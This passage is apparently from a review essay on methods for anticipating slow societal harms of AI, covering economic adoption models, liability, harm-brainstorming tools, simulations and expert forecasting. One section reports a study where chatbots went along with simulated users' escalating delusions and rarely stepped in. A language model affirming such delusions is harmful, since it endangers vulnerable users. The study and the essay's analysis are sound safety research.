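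- $\alpha$ is the sector's yearly output from the new technology, per unit of quality.
- $\rho$ is the discount rate, or how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait for it.
- $g_N$ and $g_O$ are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies' quality.
- $q$ is the logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's, so $e^{-q}$ is the old quality as a fraction of the new.
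- $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are the probability of danger and the disaster's arrival rate, as above.
- $\eta$ is the chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back after a disaster.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\rho = 0.04$, $g_N = 0.03$, $g_O = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.5$, $q = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.10$. If we set the new technology's quality to 1, a sector produces 1 unit a year with it and 0.61 with the old one, so switching adds 0.39 units a year.

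But there is also a 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 chance each year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. A stuck sector loses the output it would have had from the old technology, worth 0.61 / (0.04 − 0.01), or about 20, today. It also loses the new technology's damage minus its output each year. If the damage is 1.5, this net loss starts at 0.5 a year and grows by 3% a year, which is worth 0.5 / (0.04 − 0.03) = 50 today. The total is about 70, so the expected loss is 0.005 × 70 = 0.35 a year. That is slightly less than the gain of 0.39, so the sector should adopt. If the damage is 2, the expected loss is 0.60 a year and the sector should wait. The threshold is damage of about 1.58, where the expected loss equals the gain.

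The last column below assumes that sectors' potential damages are spread evenly between 1 and 5, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their own example:

| Probability of danger | Growth of new technology | Threshold | Sectors that should adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1.58 | 15% |
| 5%, after about 7.5 quiet years | 3% | 2.37 | 34% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 1.29 | 7% |

The second row keeps the quality gap fixed to isolate the effect of learning. The gap would actually widen in the new technology's favor during those years, which would raise the threshold to about 2.74 and the share of sectors to 43%.

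Acemoglu and Lensman's own numbers produce much longer delays. They start with a 20% probability of danger, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and assume that any disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. In the slower case, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no sector should adopt for about 18 years, partly because there is little to gain at first. If the new technology started about 65% better ($q = 0.5$), 17% of sectors should adopt at once and the rest within about 27 years. They warn of huge uncertainty about the right values. Their model is more useful for showing what makes delay worthwhile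 than for deciding how long it should last.

The model also understates how hard it is to learn about slow harms, because it assumes that everyone notices a disaster when it begins. If a harm takes five years to become visible, the first five quiet years provide no evidence about the danger, and after 7.5 years the probability of danger has fallen from 10% to only about 8%, rather than to 5%. If nobody is looking for the harm, quiet years may provide no evidence at all.

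### Why faster progress can favour slower adoption

In the table above, raising the technology's growth rate from 3% to 3.5% cuts the share of sectors that should adopt it from 15% to 7%, though many people would expect faster improvement to justify quicker adoption.

This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's quality. A system that produces better text also produces better disinformation, for example. In the calculation above, a sector stuck with damage of 1.5 faces a net loss worth 50 today. If the technology improves by 3.5% a year, the same loss is worth 0.5 / (0.04 − 0.035) = 100, and the sector should wait. Faster growth also makes the technology's distant benefits so large that the benefits lost to a short delay are small by comparison.

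The result reverses if damage stays constant as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024, *Online Appendix*) show that faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and that adoption should be much quicker overall. They argue, however, that many feared dangers of generative AI grow with its capabilities. That seems right for disinformation and fraud, but is less convincing for harms caused by a system's mistakes, such as bad medical advice, because these harms should shrink as the system improves.

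Private firms will usually adopt AI faster than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that a social media company may profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. In one of their examples, a firm's own loss is the square root of the damage to society. With the numbers in the first row of the table, firms in this example would adopt in 38% of sectors instead of 15%.

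A government could correct this by taxing each sector an amount equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore, but it would need detailed knowledge of the damage in every sector. A simpler rule would let low-damage sectors choose freely and make high-damage ones wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some version of this rule improves on leaving firms alone.

### Lock-in

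Delay would be much less valuable if society could always undo a mistake. The risk of lock-in, $\eta$, is the chance that it cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop students using language models even once it is clear that the models harm learning.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) describes two older cases. At the start of the twentieth century, some cars ran on electricity and others on petrol. Petrol cars became dominant, and significant numbers of drivers began switching back to electric ones only recently, although people had known for decades that petrol cars polluted more. Something similar happened with nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water ones and were probably safer. But submarines used light-water reactors, and private companies then drew on that experience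 to develop civilian nuclear power. Other designs fell behind, so switching became expensive.

Governments have had more success with some other products, forcing a move away from leaded petrol and from the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, even though the alternatives cost more at the time. One likely reason is that people could keep their cars and refrigerators, because only an ingredient had to change. AI may also be easier to change than to give up. OpenAI found it easier to withdraw an update to GPT-4o than to retire the model. A school could replace one chatbot with another far more easily than return to teaching without chatbots.

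Acemoglu and Lensman's formula multiplies the chance of being stuck, $\eta$, by the probability of danger, so the two matter equally. Halving $\eta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the threshold from 1.58 to 2.37, an increase that would otherwise take about 7.5 quiet years of learning. A school that keeps its older teaching materials and some exams without AI can therefore adopt sooner. This supports Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable, and Gans also wants institutions and infrastructure that make AI adoption easier to reverse.

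### Learning by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They made this assumption mostly for simplicity, though they also argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms come to light only through use, so people learn nothing about them by waiting.

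His model has two periods. In the first, a government chooses what share of the economy adopts AI, from none to all of it. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals that share. In the second, the government can expand adoption or, if adoption is reversible, withdraw AI.

For example, suppose AI would bring $10 billion of benefits in each period if everyone used it, and has a 10% chance of doing $110 billion of damage in each period. The expected damage is $11 billion a period, so a government that could learn nothing would stay away. The next table shows what different levels of initial adoption are worth on average over both periods, ignoring discounting:

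| Adoption in the first period | If it can be undone | If it cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Half | +$3.5 billion | +$1 billion |
| Full | +$8 billion | −$2 billion |

With full adoption, the government expects to lose $1 billion in the first period but learns for certain whether AI is harmful. If it can withdraw a harmful system, it has a 90% chance of gaining $10 billion in the second period and a 10% chance of gaining nothing. That is an expected gain of $9 billion, for an expected total of $8 billion over both periods. If it cannot withdraw the system, it has a 10% chance of losing another $100 billion in the second period, and the expected total falls to −$2 billion.

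Half adoption gives the government a 50% chance of discovering a harm if one exists. If it finds none, the probability of harm falls from 10% to about 5.3%, low enough to justify full adoption in the second period. Starting with half adoption is the better choice when adoption is permanent, because it limits how much of the economy can be stuck with the harm.

More generally, full adoption of a reversible technology is worthwhile in Gans's model when

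$$\mu < \frac{(1+\beta)b}{d+\beta b}$$

where $b$ is the benefit per period, $d$ the damage, and $\beta$ how much the second period counts relative to the first. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoffs give a plus.) In the example, the probability of harm can be as high as 17%, whereas without learning it would have to be below 9%.

Gans concludes that if adoption is permanent, a government that would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should hold back, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. But a government that would otherwise have refused AI may have reason to start small, because what it learns could justify wider use later.

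For slow harms, his weakest assumption is that full adoption settles the question by the second period. It did not for social media, and universal adoption can even slow learning by removing the comparison group. If a lottery decides who gets a system, researchers learn most when about half the people have it. Neither model accounts for this advantage of a partial rollout over both a general delay and a rapid launch.

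### What experiments before release are worth

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption suits harms that people can discover without widespread use. For example, researchers can study whether a chatbot makes people dependent by giving it to a few thousand volunteers. Gans's assumption suits harms that people can discover only through widespread use. Researchers can't learn from a study of volunteers whether a whole country will stop trusting recorded evidence once anyone can fake it.

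Experiments before release allow some learning without adoption, which Gans calls "lab learning". In the example above, suppose the government does not adopt AI in the first period but runs an experiment that detects a real harm with probability $p$ and never raises a false alarm. If the experiment finds no harm, the government adopts AI in the second period. The expected value of this plan, before subtracting the cost of the experiment, is $10p - 1$ billion dollars.

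An experiment that catches half of all harms is therefore worth $4 billion, about four times the value of learning through use when adoption is permanent. When adoption is reversible, the experiment would need to catch 90% of harms to match the $8 billion from full adoption. An experiment that catches less than 10% of harms is worthless in this example, because finding no harm would not be reassuring enough to change the decision. Experiments are most valuable when adoption is likely to be permanent, provided they can detect the relevant harm.

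Gans supports small-scale experiments, although people sometimes read his model as a case for speed. In his 2024 commentary, he called for more of them "to identify potential harms when it is still possible to limit their damage." He also thinks that improving learning in the lab would be a fruitful aim for policy, because the lab may be the cheapest place to learn.

He warns, however, that lab learning can detect only direct effects, not equilibrium effects, so it can mislead in both directions. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour more broadly once everyone uses it. Conversely, a test in schools might show that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, which could delay a system that would have given them useful personal tutoring in the long run.

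Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build experiments into the approval process. A regulator first decides whether to release a system immediately or test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for trials. After a trial, the regulator either releases the system to the public or withdraws it. In their model, this process achieves the best outcome for society, but a tax on expected harm does not, because developers and the regulator hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. The result depends on the sandbox revealing something useful about the effects of public release.

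### Making firms pay afterwards

A government could also let firms release AI systems and make them pay for any harm. Gans compares this option with three other policies in his paper on the direction of innovation, where firms choose between two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful. He finds that liability for actual harm does at least as well as a tax on technologies known to be harmful. The tax does at least as well as a ban on using them, and a ban on research does worst.

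Liability works well because it influences firms' decisions before anyone knows whether a technology is harmful. Suppose a technology is worth $10 million to a firm and has a 25% chance of doing $12 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $3 million. A tax that applies only to proven harms costs the firm nothing, so the firm ignores the risk. If the firm expects to be liable, it takes the risk into account, though not fully. Gans assumes that a firm can't pay more than the value it gained, so this firm expects to pay 25% of $10 million, or $2.5 million.

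Bans do badly in Gans's model partly because a harmful technology can become worth using. If more research raised its value to $20 million, the benefit would exceed the $12 million of damage. Gans accepts that this argument fails, and the case for a ban is stronger, when the damage exceeds any benefit the technology could achieve.

The harder problem with slow harms is proving what caused them. Gans assumes that everyone eventually learns whether a technology was harmful and that the responsible firms then pay, which he acknowledges is fairly optimistic. In the earlier example of a product that raises a country's suicide rate by 10%, there is only a 9% chance that the product caused any given death. A court that asks whether the product more likely than not caused a particular death would reject every claim based on these statistics alone. A firm that foresaw this would have no financial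 reason to prevent any of the deaths.

Liability is better suited to harms with an identifiable victim and a clear cause, such as fraud by an AI system. It also can't reverse lock-in. A company can compensate people for their losses, but that doesn't restore a school's old way of teaching or rebuild a profession that has stopped training beginners.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks, also describes the evidence dilemma. It says that waiting too long is dangerous, but that early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective.

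Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2025 that demanding a very high standard of evidence before regulating AI favours inaction, because it leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks. They noted that industries had used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Risks that are hard to study, such as diffuse social harms, are the most likely to be neglected, but how hard a risk is to study is a poor guide to how serious it is. Casper and colleagues still want policymakers to consider evidence, and they want early regulation to produce more of it, for example by requiring developers to assess risks and report incidents.

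Acting on weak evidence also has drawbacks. Gans uses research on medical implants to show how legal uncertainty can discourage innovation. Patenting of implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability law might be extended. This also counts against treating liability as a low-burden alternative to regulation, since the threat of liability discouraged the inventors.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what is at stake. Take 1,000 technologies like the one in Gans's model, of which 100 are harmful, and test each with an experiment that catches half of the harmful ones but also wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. It flags 50 harmful technologies and 180 harmless ones, so 78% of its alarms are false. Now suppose the government blocks every technology that the experiment flags:

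| Damage from a harmful technology | Saved by blocking 50 harmful ones | Lost by blocking 180 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | $5,000 billion | $1,800 billion |
| $30 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,800 billion |

The savings are the damage avoided minus the $10 billion of benefits that each harmful technology would also have brought. When the damage is $110 billion, the government should act on the alarms even though most are false. When it is $30 billion, acting on them does more harm than good. To decide whether to act, the government therefore needs to estimate both how likely a harm is and how large it would be.

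The government can also respond to an alarm with something milder than a ban. If it ordered a second, larger experiment that delayed release by a tenth of the period, each false alarm would cost about $1 billion in lost benefits plus the cost of the experiment, instead of $10 billion. Acting on the first alarm could then be worthwhile even with damage of $30 billion, as long as the second experiment was good at distinguishing harmful technologies from harmless ones.

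## Scenarios and simulations of social effects

Researchers must think of a harm before they can estimate how likely or how large it will be. Some have therefore built tools for listing possible harms, and others simulate how a harm might develop among many people.

### Finding the harms worth estimating

AI researchers often overlook ways their work could hurt people. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began asking for a statement of possible harms in every paper. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) surveyed early versions of 35 papers. Some researchers wrote as if only wars and mass disasters counted as harm, and some with theoretical papers suggested that the question didn't apply to their work. Boyarskaya and colleagues suspect that such gaps often come from "failures of imagination",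 a phrase they take from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke.

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, try to make the search more systematic. Their tool builds a table that crosses everyone a planned system could affect with the ways the system could go wrong. Here is a small part of such a table for software that screens job applicants:

| Who is affected | Software accepts an unqualified applicant | Software rejects a qualified applicant |
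|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Soon loses the job and struggles to get unemployment benefits back | Misses out on a suitable job |
| The company | Has an employee who can't do the work | Misses out on a good employee |

For each cell, the tool generates a short unfinished story with the reader in the role of the person affected. Paid online workers and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, then complete the story by describing a harm.

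Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five systems and collected 4,113 answers, of which they judged only 7% meaningless. The workers and GPT-3 tended to list different harms. For software that checks employees' messages for toxic language, the workers' answers and GPT-3's each covered about 14 kinds of harm per affected group, and together they covered 19. Some of that gain probably comes from having twice as many answers when the two sources are combined.

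AHA! seems less suited to harms that build up slowly. Telling people that an error happened repeatedly, rather than once, did not significantly change the kinds of harm they described. The researchers suspect that their wording was too subtle, since some versions only changed "a post" to "posts". All five systems also made yes-or-no decisions, whereas a companion chatbot can make someone dependent without making an error of that kind.

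Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they thought they would have missed. But they pointed out that the tool, which had produced more than 800 answers per system, replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that reaches developers earlier, while they are still writing the instructions for a language model. The tool compares these instructions with reports of past AI incidents and shows the most similar ones. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the product, whom it might affect and how it might harm them, and developers can edit these suggestions or add their own. Such reminders seem necessary. While designing Farsight, the researchers consulted six people without expertise in responsible AI, and none of them usually thought about harms at this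 stage.

The researchers tested Farsight on 42 Google employees. Each participant listed possible harms of an email summariser unaided, then used one of three aids on a different product, and finally listed harms of an article summariser unaided:

| Aid | People | Average change in number of harms listed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.4 |
| Simpler version of Farsight | 14 | +3.0 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.1 |

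At first, most participants looked for harms by starting from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. After using Farsight, more of them considered people who don't use the product, and harms that lead to other harms. But they disagreed about whether effects on non-users should count. When Farsight suggested that students without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, some thought this was important, while others objected that those students weren't using the AI at all, a view that would lead developers to miss spillover effects.

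It is unclear whether the extra harms were worth finding. Seven raters, including four of the researchers, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid had produced them. The average scores didn't change significantly, but the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Three of them gave the same harm, damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary, likelihood scores of 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

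### Asking the people affected

AHA! and Farsight both start from a developer's plans, whereas in scenario writing, people outside the industry write short stories about how a technology might change someone's life. Researchers then sort the stories by the harms they describe. Kimon Kieslich and colleagues did this for generative AI in the news and identified 50 kinds of harm under ten themes.

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) checked whether GPT-4 would describe the same harms when given only the themes. They asked for ten stories on each theme, and the stories kept repeating a few kinds of harm. Nine of the ten stories about well-being involved mental harm, and none involved physical harm. Ten stories is a small sample, but the result is still a good reason to start with people's own accounts. *Particip-AI* (2024) surveyed lay people about future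 uses of AI and found that the harms they named complemented expert assessments.

A list of possible harms doesn't include probabilities, whoever writes it. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), for example, gives the instructions for a brainstorming tool that asks GPT-4.1 for one specific risk in fewer than ten words. A good answer is that software "misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". This is specific enough to test, but it doesn't indicate how often the error would happen, which could be once in ten applications or once in a million.

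How often a harm comes up depends on the question, so the count doesn't show how likely the harm is. When Buçinca and colleagues asked specifically about financial strain, they got more answers about lost jobs and loans. Researchers have to get the probabilities elsewhere, often from experts.

### Rules for individuals, results for society

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individuals, called agents, follow set rules while researchers observe what happens to the whole group. It is useful for studying effects that depend on how people influence each other.

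In an invented country of one million people, 100 people start a false rumour. Everyone who shares it reaches 20 others, chosen at random. People decide whether to share it only when they first hear it, and share it with probability $p$. Early on, each person who shares the rumour leads to about $20p$ more people sharing it. If $p$ is 4%, that is 0.8 people, so each round of sharing is smaller than the last and the rumour dies out. If $p$ is 6%, it is 1.2 people, so the rounds grow until many of the people reached have already heard the rumour.

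This model is simple enough to solve approximately without a computer. If $h$ is the share of the population that eventually hears the rumour, then

$$h = 1 - e^{-(20ph + 0.002)}$$

The expression in brackets is the average number of times a person hears the rumour. The 0.002 comes from the 100 people who started it, who reach 2,000 of the million. When people hear something $m$ times on average, and who hears it is random, a fraction $e^{-m}$ never hear it at all. The results are:

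| Chance of sharing | New sharers per sharer, early on | People who hear the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 | 0.5% |
| 4% | 0.8 | 1% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 6% |
| 6% | 1.2 | 32% |
| 7% | 1.4 | 51% |

Suppose an AI system makes false stories slightly more convincing, so that the chance of sharing one rises from 4% to 6%. An experiment on individuals would accurately measure a rise of 2 percentage points, which sounds minor. In this model, that rise increases the number of people who hear the rumour from about 10,000 to about 320,000. A rise of the same size from 1% to 3% would only increase the number from about 2,500 to 5,000. Researchers therefore need to know how close society already is to the threshold to judge how much a small effect on individuals matters.

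This also makes the forecast fragile. If an experiment puts the chance of sharing at 5%, give or take 1 point, the model's forecast ranges from 1% to 32% of the population. The assumption about who talks to whom matters just as much. In real life, a person's friends tend to know each other. If half of the people each sharer reaches have already heard the rumour from a mutual friend, then even with a 6% chance of sharing, each sharer produces only 0.6 new sharers on average, and the rumour dies out.

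The rules also stay fixed, whereas people and companies react, as Facebook did when it made emergency changes in 2020. Researchers can add a rule for such reactions, but they have to guess when a company would act and how well its measures would work. More complicated models usually can't be reduced to a simple formula, so researchers run them many times with different assumptions. There is much better evidence for a harm that appears under nearly all of these assumptions than for one that appears in a single dramatic run.

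### Language models as stand-ins for people

A person's decision to share a rumour depends on more than a fixed probability, so some researchers now have a language model play each agent. In 2023 Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and his colleagues filled a simulated town, similar to the one in the video game *The Sims*, with such agents. Barnett and colleagues note that the agents behaved believably. However, believable behaviour is not enough to make a simulation reliable for forecasting social effects such as unemployment.

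Park and colleagues tested accuracy more directly in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and asked it to answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched about 69% of people's real answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's headline figure of 85%. When the model was given only facts such as a person's age, sex and race, it scored about 71% on the same measure, so the interviews helped a good deal.

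To estimate harm, researchers need to predict how people will change, not just what they currently think. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Luke Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict how different groups of participants would respond in 70 American survey experiments, given a description of each. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was just as high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, so memorization alone can't explain the accuracy.

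Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is double the true effect. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to exaggerate effects. This matters little for identifying the most harmful of several designs, but a lot for estimating how many people a design would harm.

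Later tests have been less encouraging about simulating individuals. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on a panel of Americans and on simulated versions of the same people, built from detailed earlier surveys. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with those of the real people at only about 0.2 on average. The twins' answers also varied less.

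That lack of variety is a serious problem for estimating harm, because harm often falls on unusual people. Suppose loneliness scores in a population follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and a score above 60 is concerning. About 2,300 people per 100,000 would score above 60. If simulated people had the same average but a standard deviation of 5, only about 3 per 100,000 would, so the simulation would miss almost everyone at risk.

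*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, reviews simulations that combine agent-based models with language models. It finds that researchers often checked their simulations poorly, sometimes by little more than whether the behaviour seemed believable. Critics have long complained that agent-based models are hard to check against reality, and the paper warns that language models may make this problem worse. Anyone can read a rule such as "share with probability 4%" in a conventional agent-based model, but nobody can read the rules by which a language model decides what an agent does.

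The survey experiments that GPT-4 predicted well mostly measured people's immediate reactions to something they had just read. Dependence on a chatbot takes months to develop, and for a new kind of product, the model's training data contains few accounts of people using it for that long. These simulations are therefore most trustworthy for quick reactions to familiar things, which are also the easiest effects to test on real people.

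### Rewriting the future under a new law

Barnett and colleagues used GPT-4 to explore whether Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets transparency obligations for certain AI systems, might reduce harm. For each of the 50 kinds of harm from the news study, they had GPT-4 write three stories set in the United States in 2029. Then they gave it the text of Article 50 and had it rewrite each story as if the law were in force. After discarding kinds of harm that GPT-4 couldn't depict reliably, they had 117 pairs of stories about 39 kinds of harm.

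Each of 234 Americans recruited online rated both versions of three stories on scales from 1 to 5. On average, the law lowered the severity rating by 0.38 points from 3.66, and the rating for how many people the harm could affect by 0.23 points from 3.79. Severity ratings fell significantly for seven of the ten themes, including labour and political harms, but not for education, security or social cohesion.

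In one story, a reader called Mary feels trapped by one-sided political news. In the rewritten version, AI-generated articles are labelled, so she starts to question them and looks for opposing views by human writers. The average severity rating fell from 4.67 to 2.67. But GPT-4 wrote Mary's response to the labels. The raters judged how bad her situation was in each version, and had no way to judge whether real readers would behave as she did.

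The ratings therefore measure how people perceive GPT-4's account of the law. Even the fall in severity may partly reflect the request itself, since a story rewritten to include a new law may end better whatever the law is. The researchers could have tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite some stories to include an irrelevant law, such as one on parking. If severity had fallen by 0.3 points for those stories, little of the 0.38-point fall would be due to Article 50.

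Barnett and colleagues present the method as a cheap first step before experiments or pilot schemes, which is a reasonable use for it. It can raise possibilities that a legislator hadn't considered. For example, the rewritten stories about media fatigue, where people tire of the news, received slightly worse severity ratings, perhaps because readers have to process the labels too. That difference could easily be due to chance, but an experiment with real labels could test it. The method is also likely to miss some harms. GPT-4 failed to produce usable stories about discrimination, possibly because of its safety training.

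### Simulated vulnerable users

Deliberately exposing a person with delusions to a chatbot that might worsen those delusions would be unethical. Developers can avoid this problem by testing the model with simulated users before release.

For *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 conversations in which a user develops a delusion over 12 messages, such as the belief that he has a special mission, and moves towards doing something harmful. They ran each conversation with eight language models. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and they suggested getting help or otherwise stepped in only about a third of the times they should have. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never stepped in. The models did worse when the user only hinted at his beliefs or plans.

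This is good evidence about how the models reply, and developers can act on it. Unlike a test of single replies, it can detect a model that responds sensibly at first but gradually starts to go along with the delusion. But it doesn't show how often real users have such conversations. It also can't show how the replies affect a user, because the researchers planned the delusion's progress in advance.

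*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate a user talking to a chatbot that plays a character, with each side responding to the other. The simulated user completes standard psychiatric questionnaires before and after the conversation. Vulnerable simulated users got worse in more than a third of conversations.

The second questionnaire records a language model's prediction of how a depressed person would feel after such a conversation, so this result is not a one-in-three risk to real patients. If the model tends to write stories in which troubled people get worse, the chatbot will look more dangerous than it is. A developer could check this by having the same simulated users talk to a dull but harmless chatbot. If 30% of them still got worse, most of the apparent harm would come from the simulated users. Conversations of a few dozen messages also can't show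 what happens over months, when a real user might stop seeing friends or get bored. Developers need to study real conversations to find out how common the dangerous ones are.

### Does anticipation dwell on the worst cases?

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems early enough to change the technology. Critics say it too often turns into speculation about catastrophes. The philosopher Seth Lazar sets out and answers their objections in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

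Some objections are moral. Warning about extremely powerful AI partly endorses the claims of the companies selling it, and may draw attention away from people AI is already harming. Focusing on the very worst outcomes also gives no guidance for the more likely futures in which society avoids them but still changes permanently.

Another objection is that people who make such forecasts often infer a technology's effects directly from its properties, as if users and institutions had no influence. Lazar cites early warnings that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers. The 2020 Facebook experiments partly support his scepticism, since three months of a less one-sided feed did not measurably change people's political attitudes.

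Lazar replies that forecasters should assume a plausible extension of today's systems, place it in today's institutions, and ask which harms and benefits become more likely, rather than try to predict AI's overall effect on society. For example, large platform companies already have considerable power over their users. If AI agents that carry out tasks for people spread through those platforms, he expects the agents to concentrate that power further unless something prevents it. He uses the term "technological horizon" for the range of futures that we understand well enough to analyze this way.

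This is a good answer to the charge that all anticipation is guesswork. A conditional claim about agents and platforms gives designers something specific to change. His argument that conditional claims can't plausibly contribute to hype is less convincing, because people who repeat a warning often leave out the condition. His method also doesn't estimate how large an effect would be. A claim that agents make concentrated power "more likely" would be true whether they raised the probability by 1 percentage point or 50.

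Holding today's institutions roughly constant is reasonable for a forecast about next year, but it is a further limitation for slow harms. If people gradually stop trusting recorded evidence, for example, courts and newspapers will change how they work, and those changes will affect the harm. The horizon is also hard to locate. Lazar thinks it probably includes AI that transforms almost every part of society, but he accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

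He considers a narrow focus on catastrophe simply a bad choice of subject. Boyarskaya and colleagues' findings support him, since researchers who thought of harm only as disaster overlooked harms to ordinary people. Working through a list of everyone affected, as AHA! does, is a practical way to correct this.

Judging whether anticipation works is harder, because a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) point out in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* that if developers foresee a harm and prevent it, their forecast turns out to be wrong. Lazar thinks something like this happened with discrimination by decision-making software. The harm so far has been less severe than the research might have led people to fear, and he credits the researchers who exposed the problem early and proposed remedies. He may be right, but organisations could also have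 adopted the software more slowly than expected for other reasons, and we don't know what would have happened without the warnings.

Katzman and colleagues would therefore judge developers by their process, including whom they consulted and what they did about the harms they foresaw. They imagine the US Department of Veterans Affairs giving a chatbot to veterans who are waiting for a counsellor. A team following a good process might foresee that some veterans will come to depend on the chatbot, and that managers will use its popularity to justify cutting face-to-face care. But the team could follow every step and still fail to prevent either harm. If the department first introduced its safeguards at some randomly chosen hospitals, researchers could compare how many veterans at those hospitals and at the others still saw a counsellor a year later.

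## Expert forecasts and quantitative risk models

A list of possible harms is much more useful with a probability for each. A new AI system usually has no past cases from which to calculate these probabilities, so researchers ask people to estimate them. They can ask directly how likely a harm is, or break the harm into steps, ask how likely each step is and multiply the answers.

### Turning a worry into a forecast

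Forecasters call a question resolvable if its answer can be settled later, and a good forecasting question has this property. An example is "Will fewer than 25% of adults in next year's edition of a named survey say they mostly trust the news?", which the survey results will settle. "Will AI damage trust in the news?" is a bad forecasting question because people could argue about the answer indefinitely.

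However, the better question no longer mentions AI. Trust could fall below 25% because of a scandal at a broadcaster, and a forecaster who predicted the fall would be right without knowing anything about AI. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if a stated event happens first, partly fixes this. The forecaster gives one probability that trust will fall below 25% if a company releases a realistic video generator, and another if it doesn't. But only one of those cases will happen, so nobody can check the other forecast. Confounding can also affect the gap between the two probabilities. The company may be more willing to release the generator when politics is already bitter, and bitter politics could lower trust by itself.

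Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, criticize surveys of AI experts for defining expertise narrowly and not training participants in forecasting. They recommend asking experts about what they see in their daily work. A machine-learning researcher knows the limits of the methods she uses, but has no special insight into when machines will match people at everything. Many studies also recruit superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments but often know less about the subject than experts do.

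Forecasters should first write down their estimates separately, so that a confident colleague can't sway them. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used a common procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of AI models of different abilities. Each expert read the material and made an estimate, then saw the others' estimates, discussed them for five minutes and revised their own. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to reach agreement. For the weakest model, one expert first answered 75%, while the others in the group answered about 25%. After the discussion, this expert lowered the estimate to 30%.

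Researchers then combine the estimates, often by taking the average or the median. Once they know the outcome, they can score each forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three people forecast whether a survey will find that more than 10% of teenagers talk to a companion chatbot every day:

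| Forecast | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
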